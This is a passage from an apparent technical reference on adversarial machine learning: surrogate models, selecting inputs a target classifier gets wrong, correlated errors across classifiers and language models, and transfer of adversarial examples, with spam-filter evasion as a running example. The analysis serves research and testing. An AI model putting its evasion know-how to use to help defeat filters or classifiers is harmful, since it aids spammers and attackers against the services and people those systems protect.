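The error rate reaches one half only when $p=\tfrac12$, which for such a target is the decision boundary. It approaches one half as the attacker picks inputs closer to that boundary. Mixing inputs from different regions can't raise the average above one half, because no group of inputs has a higher error rate. With $K$ classes the maximum is $1-1/K$, so a classifier of ten digits could be wrong up to 90% of the time on images that look equally like all ten.

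Shi and colleagues write in the 2018 paper that the target is "very likely to misclassify" the selected inputs. That claim is too strong for a two-class service such as DatumBox, where the selected inputs have at best an even chance of being misclassified unless the service has a bias that the attacker can exploit.

An attacker who wants a particular error, such as subjective tweets labeled objective, may do worse than one who accepts any error. Suppose the surrogate's scores show which tweets are near the target's boundary but not which side they fall on. The attacker picks tweets that the surrogate narrowly labels objective. The target will label about half of them objective, and about half of those will really be subjective. So about a quarter of the picks produce the desired error. Another quarter produce the opposite error, and the target gets the rest right. If the surrogate were a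 perfect copy of the target, the target would label all the picks objective, and about half would produce the desired error.

### Targets that break the ceiling

The ceiling applies only if the target outputs the more likely label, and many classifiers are designed not to. For example, the operator of a spam filter may set the threshold at 0.9 to avoid blocking legitimate mail. If the filter's scores are accurate probabilities, nearly 90% of the emails that score just below 0.9 are spam. The filter lets them all through, so it is wrong about nearly 90% of the emails an attacker picks from that range.

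An attacker who picked emails from both sides of the threshold would lose this advantage. The filter blocks emails that score just above 0.9, and only about 10% of those are legitimate, so picking equal numbers from each side brings the overall error rate back to about one half. An attacker trying to get legitimate mail blocked would do very badly with this filter, because it is biased toward letting mail through.

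An attacker can't detect the bias from a copy trained only on labels. The labels show where the filter starts blocking mail, but not what share of the mail at that point is spam. The surrogate's threshold doesn't help, because it depends on how the attacker trained and tuned the surrogate. The attacker could detect the bias by reading a few dozen emails from each side of the boundary.

Some biases are accidental. A filter whose training data predates a new type of scam may let every example through. Its error rate on those emails is then 100%, far above the ceiling. But the emails may score 0.05, nowhere near the threshold, so a rule that selects low-confidence inputs would miss them.

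### Attackers who know the true label

A spammer choosing among their own emails already knows that all of them are spam, so the ceiling doesn't limit this attacker. The selection rule also works badly for them. They should send the emails that the surrogate most confidently labels legitimate, because the target is most likely to let those through.

The toy filter from the start of this reference shows the difference. A spam email with two instances of "free" and one "meeting" scores 0.45 on the surrogate, just under the threshold of 0.5, so it is labeled legitimate. The same email scores exactly 0.5 on the target, which blocks it. Another spam email, with one "free" and two instances of "meeting", scores 0.04 on the surrogate and 0.05 on the target, so it gets through. The spammer should choose the second email, but a rule that prefers low confidence would choose the first.

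Attackers who alter inputs usually know the true label too, so they also aim well past the boundary, in what Biggio and Roli call "maximum-confidence" attacks. Choosing inputs near the threshold makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants the target to make mistakes, perhaps to damage a service's reputation, but who can't tell what the right answers are or doesn't want to pay someone to find out. Without the right answers, the attacker also can't tell which attempts succeeded.

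### An example with 10,000 texts

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 texts and the target gets 1,000 of them wrong. If the attacker sends texts at random, the target will get about 10% of them wrong. Now suppose the 1,000 texts nearest the target's threshold include 350 of the errors. An attacker who could pick those 1,000 texts would raise the error rate to 35%.

The attacker has only the surrogate's scores, though, and some texts will score near its threshold because it lacks data or features. Suppose that this is true of half the picks and that the target is wrong about these as often as about any other text. The error rate is then

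$$0.5\times 35\%+0.5\times 10\%=22.5\%.$$

So the 1,000 picks contain 225 errors, compared with 100 in a random selection. The attack more than doubles the error rate, but the target still gets 775 of the texts right. These numbers are invented, and a real target's errors could be more or less concentrated near its threshold.

The attacker also has to be more selective than Shi and colleagues, who sent about half of the tweets they screened for active learning. If the attacker sent the 5,000 texts closest to the surrogate's boundary, the error rate could be at most 20%, even if they included all 1,000 of the target's errors. Scoring texts on the surrogate uses no queries, so the attacker can screen a much larger pool and send only the closest few. That works only if the surrogate's boundary is accurate enough. If it is slightly out of place, the texts closest to it may all lie some way from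 the target's boundary, and being more selective won't help.

### Errors far from the threshold

In the example, 650 of the target's 1,000 errors are not among the texts nearest its threshold. Software engineers face the same problem when they test a neural network and can't afford to have people label every input. They rank the inputs so that the likely errors come first, which is called *test prioritization*. One common method uses the tested model's own scores to put the inputs nearest the decision boundary first, which is essentially the selection rule with perfect knowledge of the target's confidence.

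This method misses errors that the model makes confidently. *FAST* (2024) presents a way to improve such rankings so that they uncover more of these errors. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two classes of points arranged in interlocking crescents. A score based on closeness to the boundary flagged the errors between the crescents but gave low uncertainty to errors far from the boundary, including points unlike anything in the training data. A score based on how unusual a point was had the opposite weakness.

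Li and colleagues therefore combined the two. Their method measures how strongly a second class competes with the predicted one, and how closely the input resembles training examples of the predicted class. They tested it on six combinations of model and dataset, spanning images and text, each with ordinary, corrupted and adversarial inputs. It ranked errors better than all 23 alternatives in 14 of the 18 cases and came second in the other four.

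An attacker can't use this method directly on a black-box target, because it requires the target's training data and the values computed inside the network. They could look for inputs that are unusual in their own collection and hope that these are also unusual for the target. But the surrogate has probably learned little about such inputs, so its scores are least reliable on them.

A method for testing black-box models is closer to the selection attack. In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, Rahman and Eisty (2025) train a copy on the target's labels, adding new training inputs where the copy and the target disagree. They then make many "mutants" of the copy through small internal changes, such as adding random noise to its weights. If an input's label changes in many of the mutants, they infer that it lies in a sensitive region and that the target is likely to get it wrong, so they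 test it first.

Rahman and Eisty report that this found errors faster than the methods they compared it with. That is evidence that a copy made from labels alone can help pick inputs that its target gets wrong. However, they ranked adversarial examples, which had already been altered to cause errors. For these, the main uncertainty is whether the alteration was enough to fool this target. The selection attack must find errors among ordinary inputs, which is harder.

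Testers also use surrogates with ordinary inputs. In *active testing*, a surrogate helps to choose which inputs people should label, so that testers can estimate the target's performance from fewer labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a crude surrogate can be enough, and proposes giving a language model a few randomly chosen examples in its prompt, without further training. Unlike the attacker in Shi and colleagues' papers, testers can correct for a surrogate that chooses badly, because they get the true labels of the inputs they choose.

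### One model's confidence and another's errors

The closest measurement of how well one model's confidence predicts another's errors on unaltered inputs comes from research with a benign purpose. In 2023, users couldn't see the probabilities behind the answers of leading language models such as GPT-4, so they couldn't easily tell which answers to distrust. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, tried using another model's confidence instead. They gave the same multiple-choice questions to GPT-4 and to Llama 2 70B, an open model whose probabilities are visible. If Llama's confidence in its own answer was low, they treated GPT-4's answer as doubtful.

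The measure of success was *AUROC*, the probability that a random question the target answers correctly gets a higher confidence score than a random question it answers incorrectly. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The questions came from 12 datasets, with up to 250 from each.

| Model whose errors Llama 2 70B's confidence predicts | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B itself | 0.738 |
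| GPT-3.5 | 0.708 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4 | 0.657 |

Llama's confidence helped predict the other models' errors, but less well than it predicted its own. For GPT-4, the results also varied a lot by subject: the AUROC was 0.779 on computer security questions but only about 0.54 on TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception may well be confident about it, which would make its confidence a poor predictor of any model's errors.

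These figures translate roughly into the terms of the 10,000-text example if we assume that the target is wrong on 10% of inputs, and that the surrogate's confidence scores follow bell curves of the same width for the inputs the target gets right and those it gets wrong. If the attacker picks the tenth of inputs with the lowest confidence, the target gets about 22% of them wrong at an AUROC of 0.657 and about 27% at 0.708. Reaching 35% would take an AUROC of about 0.78. The example's more pessimistic figure, 22.5%, is therefore close to what Llama's confidence would have achieved against GPT-4 under these assumptions.

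Shi and Sagduyu's attack might not do as well, because Llama wasn't a copy of GPT-4 and hadn't learned from its answers. Llama's confidence reflected how hard the questions were for it, while a copy's confidence reflects how hard it is to predict the target's answer. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the method works because Llama can recognize difficult questions even when it can't answer them. If so, an attacker who only wants to find errors may do better with a model trained on the target's task than with a copy of the target. Such a model would also require no queries to the target.

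An attacker willing to check some of the target's answers can also train a model to predict the target's errors directly. Newer research on language models suggests that access to the target's inner workings adds little to such predictions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B and found that, when shown only the questions, each model predicted the other's correctness about as well as its own. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared models' confidence in their own answers with an outside classifier's predictions, and the classifier did about as well or better on three of six benchmarks.

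*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with three smaller models. It trained simple classifiers to predict whether a target would answer a question correctly, using either the target's internal values or another model's. Across all questions, the other model's values generally worked about as well, partly because any two of the models were either both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions. But the predictions were much less accurate on questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. On those questions, the target's own values had a small but consistent advantage for factual questions and none for mathematics.

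## Do different classifiers fail on the same unaltered inputs?

A spammer knows that all of their own emails are spam, so they don't need the near-threshold rule. They can run the emails through the surrogate and send the ones it wrongly labels legitimate. How well this works depends on how often the target makes the same mistakes:

$$P(T\text{ wrong}\mid S\text{ wrong})=\frac{P(\text{both wrong})}{P(S\text{ wrong})}$$

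Suppose a spammer has 1,000 emails, of which the target filter would let through 50 and the surrogate 60. If 30 emails get past both, half of the 60 that pass the surrogate will also pass the target. If the two filters' errors are independent, only about 3 of the 60 will, which is the same 5% success rate as picking emails at random.

A surrogate can agree with the target on nearly everything and still be poor at finding inputs the target gets wrong. When the two filters share 30 errors, they disagree on 50 emails: 20 that only the target passes and 30 that only the surrogate passes. This 5% disagreement rate is lower than any of the text copies described earlier achieved. The target still catches half of the surrogate's picks, because errors are so rare that even a few disagreements make up a large share of them.

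A surrogate that is much less accurate than the target is worse at finding inputs the target gets wrong. If the surrogate passes 200 emails that should be blocked and the target passes 50, at most a quarter of the surrogate's picks can get past the target, even if they include all 50.

The spammer would start with the emails that the surrogate most confidently labels legitimate, but a very low spam score can also come from a quirk of the surrogate that the target doesn't share.

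### Three commercial sentiment services

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, measured how often competing commercial services get the same inputs wrong. For text, they used the answers of the Google, Amazon and Baidu services that label reviews positive or negative. Nobody had picked or altered the reviews to fool the services. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published error rates.

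| Reviews | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent | Share of the best service's errors that both others repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.09% | 50% |
| Yelp | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 2.1% | 0.23% | 49% |
| IMDB | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 32% |
| WAIMAI | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.30% | 59% |

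An attacker could use the most accurate service as a surrogate for the second. On SHOP, at least 50% of the reviews that fooled the first would also fool the second, compared with 9.5% of randomly chosen reviews. On IMDB the gain is much smaller, from 21.9% to at least 32%. The 50% and 32% figures are minimums because some reviews fooled the first two services but not the third.

Shared errors also tended to survive updates. Toups and colleagues followed the services for three years, along with others that process images and speech. When a service improved, inputs that both its competitors also got wrong made up 27% of its errors before the update, but only 10% of the errors it fixed. In one update, Amazon's service corrected its errors on 78 WAIMAI reviews that all three services had got wrong, and made new errors on 78 others that its competitors were already getting wrong. An attacker's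 list of shared errors would therefore lose some entries after an update, but the total number of shared errors might not fall.

### Photographs that fooled one network

The clearest test of selection comes from images. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected unaltered photographs that fooled one type of neural network and tried them on others. They used 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and avoided classes that are easy to confuse, such as similar breeds of terrier. They downloaded new photographs of these classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, then filtered them with two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network:

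1. Each network labeled ten crops of every photograph. If it got any crop right, the researchers discarded the photograph.
2. They also discarded it if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
3. They kept at most 15 photographs for any one confusion, such as a Persian cat labeled as a lynx.
4. They went through the remaining photographs by hand and chose clear ones that showed only one of the classes.

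For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions reduced that to 1,452. The researchers chose 80 of those and say they could have chosen hundreds more with more time. The full collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs.

DenseNet-121, which wasn't used to filter the photographs in ImageNet-A, labeled only about 2% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right, so most of its photographs aren't inherently ambiguous.

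In terms of the formula, the target was wrong on about 98% of the inputs that the surrogates got wrong. Some of that may be because the downloaded photographs were harder than ImageNet's own, but there is no DenseNet score for the unfiltered downloads to check this directly. Filtering with the two ResNets removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, so most of the downloads can't have been very hard. A photograph also had to fool both networks on all ten crops, which is a much stricter selection than a spammer with 1,000 emails could make.

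The 15% limit removes photographs that the networks nearly got right. But with 200 classes, a network can give the correct class very little confidence and still be unsure which wrong class to choose. A spam filter has only two labels, so the same limit would select confident errors, with at most 15% confidence in the right label and at least 85% in the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't test how much the limit contributed, so the 98% doesn't measure what confidence adds.

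Both weaker and stronger networks misclassified most of the photographs. AlexNet, a much older network, got 1.8% right, and a ResNet-50 trained from scratch got 2.2%. A ResNet-50 first trained on photographs of places, which should have learned different visual features, got 1.6%. Training on about ten times as much labeled data raised the score to 11.4%. The best model in the paper, DeiT-base, got 28.2%. It is a vision transformer, an image model with a quite different design.

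Later models have closed the gap with people. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on captioned images from the web, got about 77% right in 2021, and Google's CoCa got about 90% in 2022. Inputs selected with an old surrogate can therefore fool almost every classifier from the same period but rarely fool a much better one.

### Text datasets filtered by a model

Hendrycks and colleagues had reason to doubt that the photographs would transfer. Language researchers were already making harder tests by *adversarial filtering*, which uses a model to help remove questions that are easy for it. According to *Natural Adversarial Examples*, questions filtered with BERT did not reliably fool even GPT-1, a weaker language model.

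The evidence comes from *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019), a test of everyday physical knowledge. Each question gives a goal, such as making an outdoor pillow, and two possible ways to do it. Bisk and colleagues filtered the questions with a method called AFLite. They trained BERT on 5,000 questions and used it to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers. They then trained many simple linear classifiers on random subsets of those lists and discarded the questions whose answers these classifiers could easily predict.

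On the remaining questions, BERT scored 66.8%, GPT-1 69.2% and RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, 77.1%. People scored 94.9%, and guessing would get 50%. BERT usually beat GPT-1 on other tests, so the filtering probably hurt BERT more. But GPT-1 still got 31% of the questions wrong, and the scores on the filtered questions alone don't show how many of those errors the filtering added. The filtered questions are also a milder test than ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that filtering for text removed only the easiest examples, while ImageNet-A kept only the hardest.

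*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a dataset from the same year, gave nearly the opposite result. It asked models to pick the right continuation of a short passage from four options. Its method came from *SWAG* (2018), which started with one real ending and many wrong ones, then repeatedly replaced the wrong endings that a classifier recognized with others that fooled it. For HellaSwag, a language model wrote the wrong endings, and the classifier to fool was the largest version of BERT.

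| Model | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|
| People | 95.6% |
| BERT-Large (used for filtering) | 47.3% |
| GPT-1 | 41.7% |
| BERT-Base | 40.5% |
| ESIM+ELMo (an older type of model) | 33.3% |
| Guessing | 25% |

Here the model used for filtering did best, and every other model did worse. However, the filtering had more freedom than a spammer would, because it could combine several misleading endings in one question. The original SWAG also shows that newer models can stop making such errors. Its filter used simpler models, and the best systems of the time scored below 60%, but BERT soon scored over 86%.

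Phang, Chen and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They filtered four text datasets with AFLite, using 18 models in turn, and tested all 18 on each filtered version. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

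Filtering with a stronger model generally made the tests harder for all models. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the examples selected using the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa. Guessing would score about 33%. The effect on the multiple-choice tests was smaller, and a few of the weakest models did slightly better when a stronger model did the filtering.

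Filtering hurt a model most when the model and the filter started from the same pretrained model. In nearly every such case the model fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. The same thing happened with ANLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool a given model. In the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa-Large, most other models did no better than chance, but RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse than chance.

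Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous examples. Five people had labeled each MNLI and SNLI example, and stronger filters selected more of the examples on which the labelers disagreed. If the labelers split three to two, a model that predicts the minority label counts as wrong. A spammer benefits less from such cases, because people can easily recognize most spam.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) describes another dataset, whose builders used a rule even closer to the spammer's. They trained two small language models on part of the data and measured their *loss* on the rest. A model's loss on an example is higher when it gives the correct answer less probability. The builders repeated this with different splits, averaged the two models' losses on each example and kept the examples with the highest average. A two-label classifier is most confidently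 wrong on the examples where its loss is highest. Averaging reduces the chance that an example's rank depends on the quirks of one surrogate.

### Shared errors among language models

To compare studies, it helps to know how much agreement chance alone would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure called *error consistency* that corrects for this:

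$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_Ta_S+(1-a_T)(1-a_S)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of inputs on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $a_T$ and $a_S$ are their accuracies. $k=0$ means no more agreement than expected by chance, and $k=1$ means the models err on exactly the same inputs. For the two spam filters with 30 errors in common, $c_{\text{obs}}=0.95$ and $c_{\text{exp}}=0.896$, so $k=0.52$. For comparison, *LAION-C* (2025), a test of image models, found values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people.

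According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), $k$ can't be high if the two accuracies are very different. For the surrogate that passes 200 emails and the target that passes 50, $k$ can be at most 0.35.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to multiple-choice questions, where two models can give different wrong answers. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after correcting for chance.

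*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer, using the answers of 71 models from one public leaderboard and 349 from another. On the first leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models.

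These percentages count only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not estimates of $P(T\text{ wrong}\mid S\text{ wrong})$. In a two-class task they would always be 100%, because there is only one wrong label. They matter to an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer from a target with many classes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates the difference between choosing the same wrong answer and failing on the same questions. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions.

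Two other results from 2026 are closer to what an attacker needs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all 15 failed on the same 16 of 480 questions in one set and the same 6 of 200 in a harder one. Both are about 3%, far more than you would predict from the average correlation between pairs of models. An attacker with several surrogates could look for such inputs by keeping only those that fool them all. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models grading texts repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of automated judge. Some of this overlap may reflect disagreement among the human graders, but the study couldn't separate the causes.

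Models' numerical errors are also correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Forecasts probably exaggerate the similarity, though, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 models carry about as much information as 1.65 models with independent errors. Unlike Kim and colleagues, the paper found no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike.

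*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that even leading models persistently disagree, and suggests that each may fail in its own ways.

### Hard inputs or common flaws

Two classifiers can share errors simply because some inputs are hard. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that comparing models with an independence baseline ignores this. Suppose 100 of the spammer's 1,000 emails look much like ordinary mail. Each filter passes one of these hard emails 40% of the time and any other email 1% of the time, independently of the other filter. Each filter then passes about 49 emails, and about 16 get past both. About a third of the emails that pass the surrogate therefore also pass the target, although the filters have no flaw in common.

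Toups and colleagues chose the independence baseline because what is hard for one type of model may be easy for another or for people. They also tested how difficulty affected shared failures, using photographs of facial expressions that ten people had labeled. The three services were more likely to fail together on photographs that people disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that everyone labeled the same way. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain why better models make more similar mistakes.

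The spammer's emails get through whatever causes the shared errors, but the cause affects which surrogate to use. If the errors come from hard inputs, any model about as accurate as the target will do, and the spammer needn't query the target to train one. If they come from common flaws, the surrogate should resemble the target as closely as possible. The results of Phang and colleagues suggest starting from the same pretrained model as the target, if the spammer can guess which one its designers used.

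## Why does an input altered to fool one model also fool another?

Papernot and colleagues found that a transfer attack can work even when the surrogate misclassifies many inputs. The attacker needs the surrogate only to find changes that would make the target's answer worse, so its gradient has to point in roughly the same direction as the target's.

### A step on the toy filter

In the toy spam filter, the target computes $z_T=2x_1-x_2-3$ and the surrogate computes $z_S=1.8x_1-1.2x_2-2.6$, where $x_1$ counts "free" and $x_2$ counts "meeting". For simplicity, we allow fractional counts. For a spam email, we use the loss $\ell=-z$, which rises as the email looks less like spam. The gradient of the target's loss is $(-2,\ 1)$, so using "free" less and "meeting" more raises the loss. The gradient of the surrogate's loss is $(-1.8,\ 1.2)$.

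The attacker can see only the surrogate's gradient, so they move the email a distance $\varepsilon$ along it. Dividing the gradient by its own length gives a step of exactly that size:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\ell_S}{\|\nabla\ell_S\|}$$

For a small step, the target's loss changes by the step multiplied by the target's own gradient:

$$\Delta\ell_T\approx\delta\cdot\nabla\ell_T=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\ell_S\cdot\nabla\ell_T}{\|\nabla\ell_S\|}=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell_T\|\cos\theta$$

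Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Its cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if following the surrogate's gradient would make the attack less effective. The formula is exact for a linear filter, but for a curved one it holds only while the step is short or the curve is gentle.

We can compare the surrogate with a worse one, $z=x_1+1.8x_2-1.5$, which treats both words as signs of spam because its training data happened to include a lot of dating spam with the word "meeting". The last column shows how far the attacker must move the email that contains "free" three times ($z_T=3$) to reach the target's boundary.

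| Gradient the attacker follows | Cosine with the target's gradient | Rise in the target's loss for a step of 1 | Step needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own, $(-2,\ 1)$ | 1 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| Good surrogate's, $(-1.8,\ 1.2)$ | 0.99 | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Bad surrogate's, $(-1,\ -1.8)$ | 0.04 | 0.10 | 30.9 |

A spammer using the bad surrogate would remove both words. Removing "free" helps, but removing "meeting" hurts almost as much, and a step of 30.9 would require negative word counts. Yet this surrogate agrees with the target on every email that doesn't contain "meeting". If few emails contain that word, the surrogate will have a very low disagreement rate and still be useless for choosing how to alter an email.

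The step must be $1/\cos\theta$ times as long as an attacker with full knowledge of the target would need. If the cosine is 0.2, the step is five times as long, which may still be within the permitted change if the target is so fragile that such an attacker would need only a fifth of that change.

### What makes a transfer likely

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues derived this formula and used it to explain why some surrogates work better than others. They identified three factors: how sensitive the target is, how closely its gradient aligns with the surrogate's, and how much the surrogate's loss varies from one training run to the next.

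Sensitivity is the length of the target's gradient, $\|\nabla\ell_T\|$. A target whose loss rises steeply is easier to fool, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. But the length only matters relative to how far the score has to move. Doubling every number in the toy filter, including the $-3$, doubles the gradient without changing any email's label. Demontis and colleagues therefore warn against comparing gradient lengths across types of model.

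Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients. It equals the fraction of a full-knowledge attack's gain that the transfer attack achieves. The attacker can't calculate it because doing so requires the target's gradient. According to *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), Katzir and Elovici found in 2021 that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular altered input will transfer to an unseen target.

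The last factor doesn't appear in the formula. It matters because attackers usually take many small steps, each time following the gradient at the new point. Imagine training the surrogate repeatedly on different samples of the same kind of data. The variance of its loss at a given input is

$$V=\mathbb{E}[\ell_S^2]-\mathbb{E}[\ell_S]^2,$$

where the averages run over the training samples. If $V$ is large, the surrogate's loss has peaks that would move or vanish if the attacker retrained it. An attack that climbs one of those peaks has found a weakness in that surrogate, and the target probably doesn't have a peak in the same place.

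Demontis and colleagues tested all this on images of eights and nines. They trained targets on 5,900 images and surrogates on another 5,900, using the true labels and without querying the target. For each type of model, including logistic regression, linear and curved SVMs, and neural networks, they made a complex version and a simple one, mostly by changing the strength of *regularisation*, a training penalty that discourages large weights and so keeps the model's output smooth.

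The simple versions had smaller gradients and were harder to fool as targets, and they also made better surrogates than the complex versions. The reported significance levels imply that attacks from the simple surrogate transferred better in all ten repetitions for each of the five types tested. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. As the formula predicts, the better aligned two models were, the closer a transfer attack came to a full-knowledge attack.

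The results were much the same for Android apps, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but not remove any. The simple surrogates did better at least nine times out of ten. This suggests that the theory may also apply to text, because an app's features, like words, are either present or absent and can't change by a small fraction.

Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, don't fit the formula because they have no gradient. On images of digits, inputs altered to fool other models easily fooled the forests too. One tree distinguished eights from nines by checking whether a certain pixel was above 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel will push some pixel past a threshold like this in most trees. On Android apps, where the attack changed only a few features,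 the forests were much more robust.

### Why a simpler surrogate can be better

A complex model can fit small irregularities in its training data, which creates bumps in its loss. An attack on it soon reaches the top of a nearby bump and stops. A simple model has fewer bumps, so the attack has to follow the broad slope of the loss, which is the part that two models trained on similar data are most likely to share.

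This applies to versions of one type of model. It doesn't mean that logistic regression makes a better surrogate than a neural network, and a surrogate too simple to learn the task will have the wrong slope. There is also some disagreement about how much smoothness matters. *RobustBlack* (2024), which tests black-box attacks against defended image models, notes conflicting results on whether altered inputs transfer better when they lie in a flat part of the loss.

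Attackers can also reduce the influence of the surrogate's quirks without retraining it. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that randomly resizes and pads the image before each step of the attack. The alteration then has to work on many versions of the image, so it is less likely to rely on a quirk of the surrogate. Alterations made this way fool other models considerably more often, though they fool the surrogate slightly less often.

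### Going well past the boundary

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, then tested whether the altered images fooled other networks. Searching for the smallest change is poorly suited to transfer because it leaves the image barely across the first network's decision boundary.

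In one experiment, researchers split a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits in half. They trained two networks with different layouts on the first half and a third network on the second half. They altered test images just enough to fool the first network, then scaled up the same alterations for a second test. The sizes in the table are typical changes per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart.

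| Network that receives the images | Error with the smallest change (0.06) | Error with the change scaled up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Different layout, same training images | 26.2% | 98% |
| Same layout, different training images | 5.9% | 43% |

Random noise of either size caused error rates under 3%, barely higher than on clean images. Size alone therefore does little, and the larger changes work because they go further in a damaging direction.

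In the toy filters, moving the spam email along the good surrogate's gradient brings it to the surrogate's boundary after a step of 1.29 and to the target's after 1.35. A step of 1.3 therefore fools only the surrogate, while a step of 2 takes the email well past both boundaries and fools both filters.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the gap between the boundaries of real models. They moved digits in the direction that fooled one neural network and recorded where the digits crossed that network's boundary and another network's. The average distance to the first boundary was 1.64, or about 0.06 per pixel, which is close to what was needed to fool Szegedy and colleagues' networks. The second boundary was on average only 0.32 away from the first. Tramèr and colleagues allowed alterations of length 5, much longer than the average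 distance to either boundary. The gaps were much larger when the surrogate was an SVM, which they think is due to how their SVM handled ten classes.

Biggio and Roli's "maximum-confidence" attack, which pushes the input as far as the limit allows, is therefore the natural choice for transfer, and Demontis and colleagues use it for this reason. A minimum-distance attack is more useful for measuring how robust a known model is. It also makes simple surrogates look better than they should in a comparison, because fooling them takes bigger changes. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests, the most heavily regularised model produced the alterations that transferred best, but they were more than twice the size of those from the neural networks. Demontis and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every surrogate the same limit.

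When an attacker selects unaltered inputs near the surrogate's threshold, a small gap between the two models' boundaries can determine which label the target gives, and the target's error rate usually can't rise much above one half. The error rate on altered inputs can go higher because the attacker can move them far enough that both models should give the wrong label.

### Nearly linear models

None of this explains why two models' gradients should align. A neural network's decision boundary can take almost any shape, and Szegedy and colleagues speculated that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet close to every input, just as the rational numbers are extremely rare yet close to every real number. If so, it would be odd for different networks to have them in the same places.

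Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Suppose a linear model has $n$ inputs with an average weight of size $m$. If the attacker changes every input by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, the score before conversion to a probability moves by

$$\Delta z=\varepsilon\,m\,n.$$

With 784 pixels and weights of 0.1, an attack that changes each pixel by 0.05 shifts $z$ by 3.9, which would lower a model's confidence in the right answer from 95% to 28%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift $z$ by only about 0.14. Designers build modern networks from parts that behave linearly because these are easier to train, although the networks aren't linear overall.

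Adversarial examples may transfer because models trained for the same task learn similar weights. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, illustrates this with two logistic regression models trained on different images to tell threes from sevens. Their weights ended up similar, so the same changes fool both.

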